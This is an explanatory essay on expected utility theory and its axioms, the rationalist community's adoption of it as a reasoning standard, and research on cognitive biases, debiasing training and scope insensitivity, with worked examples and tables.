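# Expected utility as the rationalist community's standard of reasoning, and how it became a model of machine minds

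## What expected utility says, and who made it a standard

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A person following it scores every possible outcome, multiplies each score by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists and mathematicians built the modern theory in the middle of the twentieth century, and it is still the orthodox theory of rational choice. From 2006 on, an online community that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong adopted it as the standard for everyday human reasoning as well. Members of this rationalist community also wrote many of the early arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and those arguments often describe a future AI as a maximizer of expected utility. A rule about how people ought to choose thus also became a description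 of how machines will choose, though the rule could be right even if the description is wrong.

### Gambles, utilities and money

A gamble, in the technical sense, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Buying a lottery ticket counts, but so does taking a job or crossing a road. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. The expected utility of an option $A$ is then

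$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person picks $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

A person can maximize expected utility and still be cautious about money, because utility need not rise in proportion to dollars. Suppose someone's utility for money is the square root of the amount, so that each extra dollar adds a little less than the one before. This person can have 40 dollars for certain, or a coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing. The flip has the higher expected value, 50 dollars, but its expected utility is only 5, half of the square root of 100. The sure 40 dollars has a utility of about 6.3, the square root of 40. So a person who maximizes expected utility takes the 40 dollars, and would take any sure sum above 25 dollars over the flip.

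The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made this point in 1738, with a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells, it makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket and no sense for a pauper, though the odds and the prizes are the same for both. The same entry, which covers expected utility, also has an example to show that the sizes of the numbers matter and not just their order. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Here are two ways to score the outcomes:

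| | First scoring | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, nothing to carry | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, with an umbrella to carry | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

Both scorings rank the outcomes identically, yet the walker should take the umbrella on the first and leave it at home on the second.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed inferring such numbers from the gambles a person would accept, since nobody finds them by looking inward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. She is offered either Bangkok or a lottery between the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she no longer minds which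 she gets. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The endpoints are arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is the same information on another scale.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The holiday method takes for granted that people rank lotteries by expected utility, which is the very thing in question. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way around this. They started from bare preferences, with no numbers attached, and asked which patterns of preference a utility function could represent. In the modern statement of their result, the preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

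- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both gambles. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

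Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The proof is a more general version of the holiday method. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes from the worst, which gets a utility of 0, to the best, which gets 1. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching best-or-worst gamble, without making the whole better or worse. The result is a single overall chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. By the ordinary rules of probability, that chance equals the sum of each outcome's probability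 times its utility. Anyone who prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one therefore ranks gambles by expected utility.

In this argument, Cardiff has more utility because the person prefers it, not the other way around. The number is a summary of what she would choose.

Philosophers have disputed every axiom. Completeness looks doubtful when the options differ in kind, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Continuity seems to fail for anyone who says that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for 10 dollars, although the same person would probably cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill. Independence attracts the most criticism, mainly because of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom and feel no regret. Independence is missing from von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms.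 *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, by Fishburn and Wakker, traces the gap to a technical choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined the mixing of gambles on whole classes of equally good gambles instead of on single ones, which builds the axiom in without stating it. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first put independence into print in 1950, in the same journal issue.

### What the theorem leaves open

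The axioms govern how preferences relate to one another, not what the preferences are for, so a saint and a miser can both satisfy them. They don't favour selfishness, though the word "utility" has misled many people into thinking so. Someone who would rather give to charity than eat lavish dinners, or who would die to save a child, can have a utility function that scores those outcomes higher than the alternatives.

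The theorem also gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Suppose two people both rank the three holidays as above, with Bangkok at 3/4, and a travel agent has one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to give them. On the scale from 0 to 1, their utilities add up to 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. But the scale is arbitrary, and multiplying the first person's numbers by ten changes nothing about her preferences. The total is then 10.75 if she gets Cardiff and 8.5 if she gets Bangkok, so the choice of units determines which distribution looks better. Anyone who wants to add up welfare across people needs a further premise about how their scales compare.

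More basically, the theorem does not establish the norm. LessWrong's wiki entry *expected utility* credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with a proof that a rational agent ought to have utility-maximizing preferences. They proved that obeying the axioms is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. The "ought" depends on the separate claim that a rational person must obey the axioms, which needs its own defence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to defend it by arguing that people who break the axioms could end up paying for something they might have kept for free. Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

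Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with gambles whose odds are given, like those of a roulette wheel, but most real decisions come with no such odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed this limitation by publishing a longer set of axioms that imply both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities. A person whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if she had a definite degree of belief in every relevant event. When rationalists speak of their probability that some technology will arrive by 2030, they mean a number of this sort.

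### A test, a procedure and a description

People use the formula in three ways. They use it to test whether a person's choices are consistent, by checking whether any utility function fits all of them. They use it to make decisions, by writing down outcomes, probabilities and utilities and doing the multiplication. And they use it to describe how a mind works, claiming that some person or machine actually chooses this way, so that an observer who knew its beliefs and utilities could predict what it would do.

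Only the consistency test follows at all directly from the theorem. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes expected utility maximization as an ideal that is fairly common among rationalists, and notes that the theorems require people only to act as if they were maximizing. Similarly, most people eat roughly the same number of calories each day without counting them. A person could pass the test through habit and good instincts, and could fail it despite constant calculation if the numbers were badly guessed. Karnofsky also suspects that real people do not even act as if they maximized, but thinks this may not matter much.

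His example of the procedure is travel insurance that costs 10 dollars. If there is a 1% chance of needing it, and it would then refund a 500-dollar fare, it is worth 5 dollars, so the traveller should decline. This is a calculation of expected value, since it adds up dollars and not utilities. The difference hardly matters for an air ticket, but many people who used the same calculation for a house would wrongly decline fire insurance.

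Philosophers call a theory normative if it concerns how people ought to choose, and descriptive if it concerns how they do choose. As a descriptive theory, expected utility makes false predictions in many real situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges this but says that these failures do not settle how people should decide, much as students' mistakes are no evidence against arithmetic. LessWrong's writers knew the distinction well. A decision theory FAQ from 2013, which the user crazy88 co-wrote, separates normative from descriptive theory and adds a prescriptive part, about how imperfect choosers can get closer to the normative model. Most of what the community did for people was prescriptive in this sense.

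The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez divided the theory's jobs in a similar way, into guiding action, assessing choices, and explaining and predicting them, and argued that no single version of the theory can do all three. Buchak (2009), in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, discusses a surgeon whose patient is a notorious murderer. The surgeon values "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" differently, although these are the same event. Someone assessing the surgeon's choices should count them as one outcome and call the surgeon inconsistent, while a psychologist predicting those choices should count them as two. Bermúdez also concluded that decision theory cannot properly fill any of the roles, because they depend on one another. Buchak is mostly convinced that no single version can fill all three roles, but much less convinced that the theory can fill none. The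 first conclusion is enough to rule out a common mistake, which is to treat an argument that ideal choosers would maximize expected utility as evidence that some actual mind does.

### The community that adopted it

The rationalist community grew out of an interest in AI. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival, to 6 February 2000. In July of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has no doctorate and works outside academia, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The writing on human bias came more than six years later. Some members had been thinking about AI from the start, so the community did not simply settle on a theory of human reasoning and then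 apply it to AI.

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias, with Yudkowsky as the other main author and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the early contributors. The blog also covered AI, and in the last two months of 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long debate there about how suddenly a self-improving AI might overtake everyone else. On his personal website, Yudkowsky describes his interests in human reasoning and in AI that can rewrite itself as two hats. In his account of the first, probability theory and decision theory supply "the formal math" of sanity, and experimental psychology shows how people think in practice.

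LessWrong went online in a test version on 26 February 2009 and opened to users' posts on 5 March. Yudkowsky seeded it with his essays from Overcoming Bias, arranged in thematic "sequences" that became the community's shared reading. In 2011 and 2012, a group around the Singularity Institute set up the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on bias and on techniques from mathematics and decision theory. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong*, Yudkowsky turned to fiction around 2013 and Scott Alexander, another leading contributor, moved to his own blog, and by 2015 activity on the site had dropped to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. That team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and still runs the site.

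By then the community overlapped heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, had founded its Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. The overlap included funding as well as ideas. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, gave the Center for Applied Rationality more than 1.3 million dollars in two grants, and gave MIRI 500,000 dollars despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed. By the EA Forum's count, three funders had given LessWrong and Lightcone more than 5 million dollars by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 2.3 million of this, the Future Fund gave 2 million, and Open Philanthropy gave 760,000.

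AI safety has since grown, and many people in the field have no tie to any of these groups, but the old institutions are still part of it. LessWrong remains one of the main places where researchers post and argue about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. By 2024 MIRI's leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and they shifted the institute's priorities towards regulation and public persuasion. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made that case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

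## How research on bias became a standard for personal reasoning

Most of the evidence that people do not maximize expected utility comes from the heuristics-and-biases programme, a series of experiments that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started around 1970. They gave people short problems about chance and choice, and compared the answers with what probability theory and expected utility require. They used "heuristic" to mean a mental shortcut, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These shortcuts often work, but they also produce errors in a predictable direction, called biases.

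### What makes an answer wrong

An experimenter who calls a judgment biased needs a standard to compare it with. In studies of perception, a ruler can provide that standard. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) likens its method to these studies but concedes that there is no ruler for probabilities. Two people who know different things can reasonably give different probabilities to the same event, and outside games of chance, probability theory seldom gives a single correct number. It only restricts how one person's probabilities fit together, so the experimenter looks for answers that cannot all be right.

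For example, they asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median guess was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median guess was 4.7. Every word of the first kind is also a word of the second kind, so the second number has to be at least as large. The two estimates therefore can't both be right, whatever the novel contains.

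The standard for choices is expected utility, or expected value when the stakes are modest. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, describe a man who has spent a nonrefundable 200 dollars on one program. A second program now promises him 100 dollars more than the first. Only future outcomes enter the calculation, so he should switch. If he stays because of the 200 dollars, he is honouring a sunk cost, which psychologists count as a bias.

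### The Linda problem

The programme's most famous problem describes an invented woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

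Write $T$ for "Linda is a bank teller" and $F$ for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Then

$$P(T) = P(T \text{ and } F) + P(T \text{ and not } F)$$

The last term can't be negative, so the chance that Linda is a bank teller is at least as large as the chance that she is both a bank teller and a feminist. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she is a bank teller and, if she is, a 90% chance that she is also a feminist. The chance that she is both is then 4.5%. No description of Linda can reverse this order. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students judged by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

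When they saw the two options together, the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out with several new versions of the problem.

| Version of the problem | People | Share who favoured "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
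| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win 10 dollars | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

They also asked internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. In problems of this type, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. When asked how they had understood the question, 60 of 62 said they had assumed that a patient with a listed symptom could also have others, so there is very little support for the defence that they misread it.

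People may also just use the word "probable" loosely. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman dropped the word and asked students to bet on a sequence of die rolls. The die had four green faces and two red ones and would be rolled 20 times, and students would win $25 if their sequence turned up. The options included red, green, red, red, red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Among students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer one.

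Misreading therefore doesn't explain the error in general, though it may account for some of the 85%. The figure also depends heavily on format, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to elicit errors, so the results don't measure how often people reason this way in ordinary life.

### From a finding about students to a duty

Studies of bias measured how groups performed, such as the percentage of undergraduates who failed a trick question. Members of the rationalist community applied the findings to their own reasoning. In his first post on Overcoming Bias, which Bensinger quotes at length in *Minds*, Yudkowsky compared rationality to a martial art and wrote that "it is our own mental limbs that we must move." He argued that people cannot redesign their brains, just as fighters cannot redesign the human body, but they can use the science to correct their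 own habits of thought.

On 16 March 2009, eleven days after LessWrong opened to users' posts, Yudkowsky published *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*. The essay defines epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". It discusses a companion to the Linda problem, in which people think it less likely that a man called Bill plays jazz than that he is an accountant who plays jazz. To explain why this is a mistake, Yudkowsky cites psychologists' two gold standards, probability theory and decision theory, which he treats as laws that apply to everyone. The same mathematics applies to working out where your bookcase is and to estimating the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head, and decision theory applies whatever a person's goals are.

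He adds that nobody can carry out the full calculations, which is why there is a whole website rather than a single page of axioms. People have to learn their own flaws and overcome their biases. He says he cares about the laws because he expects this style of thinking to produce more accurate beliefs. That is partly an empirical claim, since people who try to follow the laws could turn out to do no better than people who don't.

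Tversky and Kahneman were less hopeful. The statistician Dennis Lindley had told them that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", but they disagreed and suspected that incoherence goes more than skin deep. This makes self-correction harder than the word "overcoming" suggests. A student can repair the mistake about Linda by raising the probability of "bank teller" or by lowering that of "feminist bank teller". The conjunction rule requires her to change something but doesn't determine which of her two opinions was wrong.

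### Whether the subjects or the norm are at fault

In the summer of 2006, before the community had a blog, Yudkowsky posted a passage about Linda to SL4, the mailing list on superintelligent AI. The passage came from his book chapter on judging global risks. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, replied that the students had correctly understood the question as it would be meant in ordinary conversation. He argued that people normally fill in what a speaker leaves out, and that the strictly logical reading is the bizarre one. This was the misreading defence again, and the 1983 tests had already undercut much of it.

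Loosemore made a newer point about another experiment in the same passage. One group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. A separate group estimated the chance of a California earthquake that causes such a flood, and gave higher probabilities. He suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, while the second assumed that the earthquake would cause a flood and estimated only the chance of a deadly earthquake. He offered this as a possibility that needed testing. It is quite plausible, but the students' reasoning would still be wrong. An insurer whose staff reasoned this way would charge more to cover floods caused by earthquakes than to cover all floods.

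Loosemore's larger worry was that AI researchers who believe thought is, or should be, the calculation of probabilities might see only bad design in human minds and miss abilities more powerful than that calculation. The Linda experiments show that people break a rule of probability, but they don't show whether the best way to build a mind is to have it follow that rule explicitly.

Academic psychologists had been arguing over similar questions for years. The best-known critic is the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who debated Kahneman and Tversky in print in 1996. Many statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, and Gigerenzer pointed out that on their view there is no correct probability that Linda is a bank teller. He also argued that many biases disappear when the question is about frequencies. When people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank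 tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer give the higher number to feminist bank tellers.

Kahneman and Tversky could reply that they had found the frequency effect themselves. They thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group sits inside the other, which helps reasoners avoid the error but doesn't show that there was no error. Frequencies also don't always help. The question about words in a novel asked for frequencies, and the students still gave impossible answers. Collins's review of the exchange, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reaches a mixed verdict that seems about right. He has sympathy for Gigerenzer's own programme and agrees that many of the proposed heuristics need closer scrutiny, but has much less sympathy for the attempt to discredit Kahneman and Tversky's findings.

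Gigerenzer's own programme, called ecological rationality, judges a rule of thumb by how well it fits the environment in which people use it, rather than by whether it obeys the axioms. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without estimating speed, wind or spin. Gigerenzer and his colleagues also found that rules that use one good clue and ignore the rest can predict new cases better than standard statistical methods, particularly when data are scarce. This finding challenges the view that rationality means using all the evidence. Defenders of the Bayesian standard reply that a reasoner who knows the data are thin and noisy should expect simple rules to do well, so probability theory can justify using them. The remaining dispute is about whether, in practice, people do better by studying the laws or by collecting good rules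 of thumb.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West instead studied who gives the textbook answer. On many of these problems, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, gave it more often. Stanovich and West argued that this supports the norm, since if the textbook were wrong, we would expect the best reasoners to reject it. One reply is that the SAT also rewards reading a question the way the examiner intends, so the correlation may reflect test-taking habits. Expertise also gives less protection than the argument suggests. When Tversky and Kahneman mixed the two Linda statements with six others, 85% of Stanford doctoral students in decision science ranked the two in the wrong order, against 89% of students with no training in statistics. West, Stanovich and Russell Meserve later studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in other people than in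 oneself. They found it was larger in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication, an uncomfortable result for a community of clever people trying to correct themselves.

A more recent proposal keeps expected utility but moves it up a level. In resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, the thing to optimize is the way of thinking, and thinking has a price:

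$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\;\big(\mathbb{E}[U(\text{result of using } h)] - \text{cost}(h)\big)$$

Here $h$ ranges over the mental procedures that a person could use, and the cost term covers time and effort. In anchoring, for example, people's guesses stay too close to a number they have just seen. Perhaps they start from that number, adjust step by step, and stop when another step would take more time and effort than the extra accuracy is worth. On this account, the guess is biased even though the person is thinking as well as a limited mind can. The standard objection is that a theorist who can set the cost term freely can make almost any mistake look optimal, so someone has to measure it independently. The Linda problem is also hard for the theory to explain, because the correct answer takes so little computation. But the proposal narrows the disagreement with Yudkowsky, who also accepts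 that nobody can do the full calculation.

### Whether training works

Even if the norm is right, a duty to correct oneself makes little sense unless people can do it. The community has collected some data on itself. *2012 Survey Results* reports that 1,195 people responded to that year's LessWrong survey, and about 1,100 of them answered at least one of five questions that the Center for Applied Rationality had adapted from research on bias.

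In one question, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. In another question, one hospital has about 45 births a day and another has about 15. Which has more days when over 60% of the babies are girls? The smaller one does, because percentages vary more in small samples. In the anchoring question, people received a random number before estimating the height of the tallest redwood. The table compares respondents in the bottom and top thirds of a combined measure of involvement with the site.

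| Question | Earlier studies | Least involved | Most involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Anne and George: correct | 14% | 31% | 58% |
| Two hospitals: correct | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Prefers 75 dollars in 60 days to 55 dollars now | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Anchoring: rise in the guess per extra foot in the random number | 0.28 to 0.55 feet | 0.09 feet | 0.17 feet |

LessWrong's users did much better than the subjects of the earlier studies. The most involved users did better than the least involved on the first two questions, but not on anchoring. Intelligence explains little of the gap: on the Jack question, it shrinks from 27 percentage points to 24 after controlling for test scores. Still, a one-time survey can't show whether the site taught people to answer better or whether people who already answered well were more likely to stay. Regular readers of a site about biases will also recognise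 trick questions.

The Center also followed up its own workshop participants. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared surveys that people filled in shortly before a four-day workshop and about a year afterwards. Of 196 participants, 135 completed both. They reported being happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work, but Keys found no significant change in their biases. Correct answers to the Jack question rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% after, a difference that chance could easily produce. On three other measures, the participants showed no significant bias to begin with. Each bias question went to only half the sample at a time to prevent practice effects, which left the study too weak to detect modest improvements.

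The study had no control group. Keys discusses this at length, along with dropout and the chance that participants signed up at a low point and would have recovered anyway. Dropout was probably a small problem, since the Center followed up after the last two workshops until 88% of participants had replied, and the average improvement was the same. The reliance on self-report is a more serious problem. The two largest gains were in planning projects well and in finding emotions helpful rather than a hindrance. Keys advises putting less stock in both, because the workshop teaches participants which answers are good.

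Evidence from outside the community is somewhat better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 students. On average, training improved performance by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Every trial had a high or unclear risk of bias in its methods, and the review found some sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished. The habit of judging by resemblance, which leads to the Linda error, seemed especially hard to change. The University of Queensland's news release about the review, *Change my mind* (2025), adds that training on a range of biases helped most.

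Other studies found that training can help with particular errors. *Adieu Bias* reports that after a short explanation of the conjunction fallacy and two other classic mistakes, most French-speaking trainees could solve similar problems, and many now did so at the first, intuitive attempt. Solving similar problems still falls far short of reasoning well about unfamiliar matters. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports a broader benefit. High school students who had learned to resist seeing causes where there are none were still helped by the lesson six months later, on a task with different content and a different set-up.

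The largest effects come from the study by Bishop and colleagues, who compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other philosophy classes. In the critical thinking classes, the teacher began with easy cases, got students to commit to a rule, and gave them a rhyme to help them remember it ("If something impresses, it probably regresses"). The students worked on harder cases for the rest of the semester, and the teacher reminded them of their commitment when they broke the rule. Before the course, the critical thinking students rated a sunk cost as a fairly strong reason to carry on, 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterwards they rated it 1.4, while the other students stayed at about 5.5. The trained students also improved at handling opportunity costs, regression to the mean and the difference between correlation and cause. They did not improve on the gambler's fallacy, which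 hardly anyone had committed before the course. They still accepted most of the sound arguments that the researchers had mixed in, so they had not simply learned to reject everything.

Sixteen months later, the improvements were still large on new questions, but only 94 of the 397 students replied, and just 28 of them had taken the training. Students had chosen their own classes, and each test had only one question per rule. The later test also used the same format as the earlier ones, and one of its authors had taught the course. A former student might well remember the rhyme about wasted money when answering such a questionnaire but still sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

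## Scope insensitivity and the slogan "shut up and multiply"

Yudkowsky based his best-known advice about doing good on scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a good or a harm almost the same however large it is. His 2007 post *Scope Insensitivity* opens with a survey in which three groups of people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. He concluded that people who want to help effectively have to reason from the numbers, because their pity for an oil-soaked bird doesn't grow with the number of birds. In January 2008 he shortened this advice to the slogan "shut up and multiply".

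### Birds, wilderness and sick children

The bird survey came about because of an oil spill. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska, and Exxon faced claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists estimate the monetary value of such harm with contingent valuation, in which they describe a problem and a plan to fix it, then ask people what they would pay for the plan. Exxon expected its opponents to use this method and hired economists to test it.

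*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 people recruited in two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaire was about ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, where migrating waterfowl land and die. A proposed rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. After a reminder of their income, their expenses and other uses for the money, people stated the most their household would agree to pay each year. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of birds saved and in a phrase that compared this number with the 8.5 million waterfowl on the same migration route. William Desvousges, who led the work, had expected the method to pass such a simple test.

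A second experiment, with 1,607 people, compared a plan for only small oil spills with a plan for all spills. When people named their own amount to pay, the average was higher for the plan that covered only small spills.

The 2007 post also mentions a study in which residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. Yudkowsky later wrote that these areas were in Ontario, apparently by mistake, since the Ontario study he had cited was about lakes.

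The worst case he had heard of came from *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, in which Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute to a costly treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The sum needed was the same in both cases, but people gave far more for the single child. Details such as a photograph raised contributions for a single child but barely changed them for the group. This last result may be unreliable, because a 2024 replication with 2,003 Americans found no sign that identifying a single victim raised contributions.

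Psychologists have two main explanations for such results. People may picture one exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, and the picture is the same whatever the number of birds. Or they may be buying the satisfaction of having done their part, which costs about the same for any good cause. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes an experiment that gives some support to the first explanation. People who only read that 500 people had died were no sadder than people who read that 15 had, but among people who saw photographs of the supposed dead, 500 deaths caused more sadness than 15.

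### Why the feeling is supposed to be the mistake

Yudkowsky gave his fullest argument on 28 January 2008, in an essay now on the site Read the Sequences as *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. People would rather save more lives than fewer, even after reflection, but their feelings hardly get stronger as the number of lives rises. One of the two has to give way, and Yudkowsky thinks it should be the feeling. He trusts our intuitions about where we want to go more than our intuitions about how to get there, because experiments have often found that the second kind change with the wording of the question.

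Someone could instead conclude from the study of the sick children that one child's recovery is worth less when seven others recover too. Yudkowsky replies that the world already has well over a billion other children, and nobody thinks their good fortune makes it pointless to help this one. He also argues that people who repeatedly act on such feelings can end up saving fewer lives. If $100 can fund either one effort that saves 50,000 lives or five efforts that save 5,000 each, a donor equally moved by all six may well pick the five and save half as many people.

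The philosopher Paul Gowder had objected that this position itself rests on intuitions. Yudkowsky agreed, and answered that there is nothing else to argue from. In his view, moral thinking means using some intuitions, including those about general principles, to correct others.

But "more is better" is a weaker claim than "twice as many is twice as good", and only the second justifies multiplying. To get there, Yudkowsky adds that the value of saving a life doesn't depend on how many other people exist or how well they are doing. If each extra life is worth the same amount $v$ whatever else has happened, then

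$$V(n) = V(n-1) + v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(n) = n\,v$$

where $V(n)$ is the value of saving $n$ lives. This premise is plausible for strangers' lives, but no survey about birds could establish it, and the axioms of expected utility don't contain it.

### Whether people really ignore quantity

After the Exxon Valdez spill, the economist Richard Carson led Alaska's survey, which estimated that Americans would have paid about 3 billion dollars to prevent a similar spill. He was on the other side of the dispute from the Exxon team, and both sides had a stake in the result. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger good. He blames most failures to find this difference on small samples, confusing questionnaires, or settings such as shopping malls where people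 are inattentive.

Carson also re-examined the famous examples. From a graph of the Ontario results, he worked out that people would pay about 50% more for all the province's lakes than for those in one small region. In a wilderness survey from the same collection of Exxon-funded research as the 28% figure, people offered $28.54 to protect one large area and $78.90 to protect all 57.

The bird survey held up better. Carson found that the answers rose somewhat with the number of birds after he trimmed the most extreme ones, but he conceded that anyone who trusts a quick survey in a mall should count it as evidence of insensitivity. In a later study, 87 people answered the same questionnaire while thinking aloud, and the result depended heavily on two very large answers.

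| Birds saved | Share of all birds, as worded | Actual share | Average, Atlanta malls | Average, thinking aloud | Thinking aloud, without the two largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | 0.02% | $80 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | 0.2% | $78 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | 2.4% | $88 | $122 | $88 |

The wording in the second column suggests another defence. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, argues that the three percentages sounded nearly alike, and that many professional ecologists would have answered the same way. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a mall with 1% and 10% of the birds at stake, people offered considerably more for the 10%. This shows that they can respond to quantity, but it is less convincing as a defence of the original answers, since the actual shares differ a hundredfold,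 just as the numbers of birds do.

Thinking in percentages is also harder to defend when the victims are human. In another study that Yudkowsky cites, people supported a health programme much more strongly if it would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees in a camp of 11,000 than if it would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. If both programmes save 4,500 people, the size of the camp shouldn't matter, though some participants may have taken the higher success rate as a sign of a better programme.

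Much of the disagreement is about what counts as passing. A survey passes Carson's test if people offer more money for a larger good, while multiplying requires the amount to rise in proportion. Yudkowsky's post gives an example from a paper by Carson and a colleague. When the risk from chlorinated drinking water was 600 times higher, people offered 15.23 dollars instead of 3.78 to remove it, about four times as much. That could satisfy an economist testing whether people notice scope at all, but it is far from proportional. In two of the best surveys on Carson's list, both done face to face, people offered almost double for the larger good.

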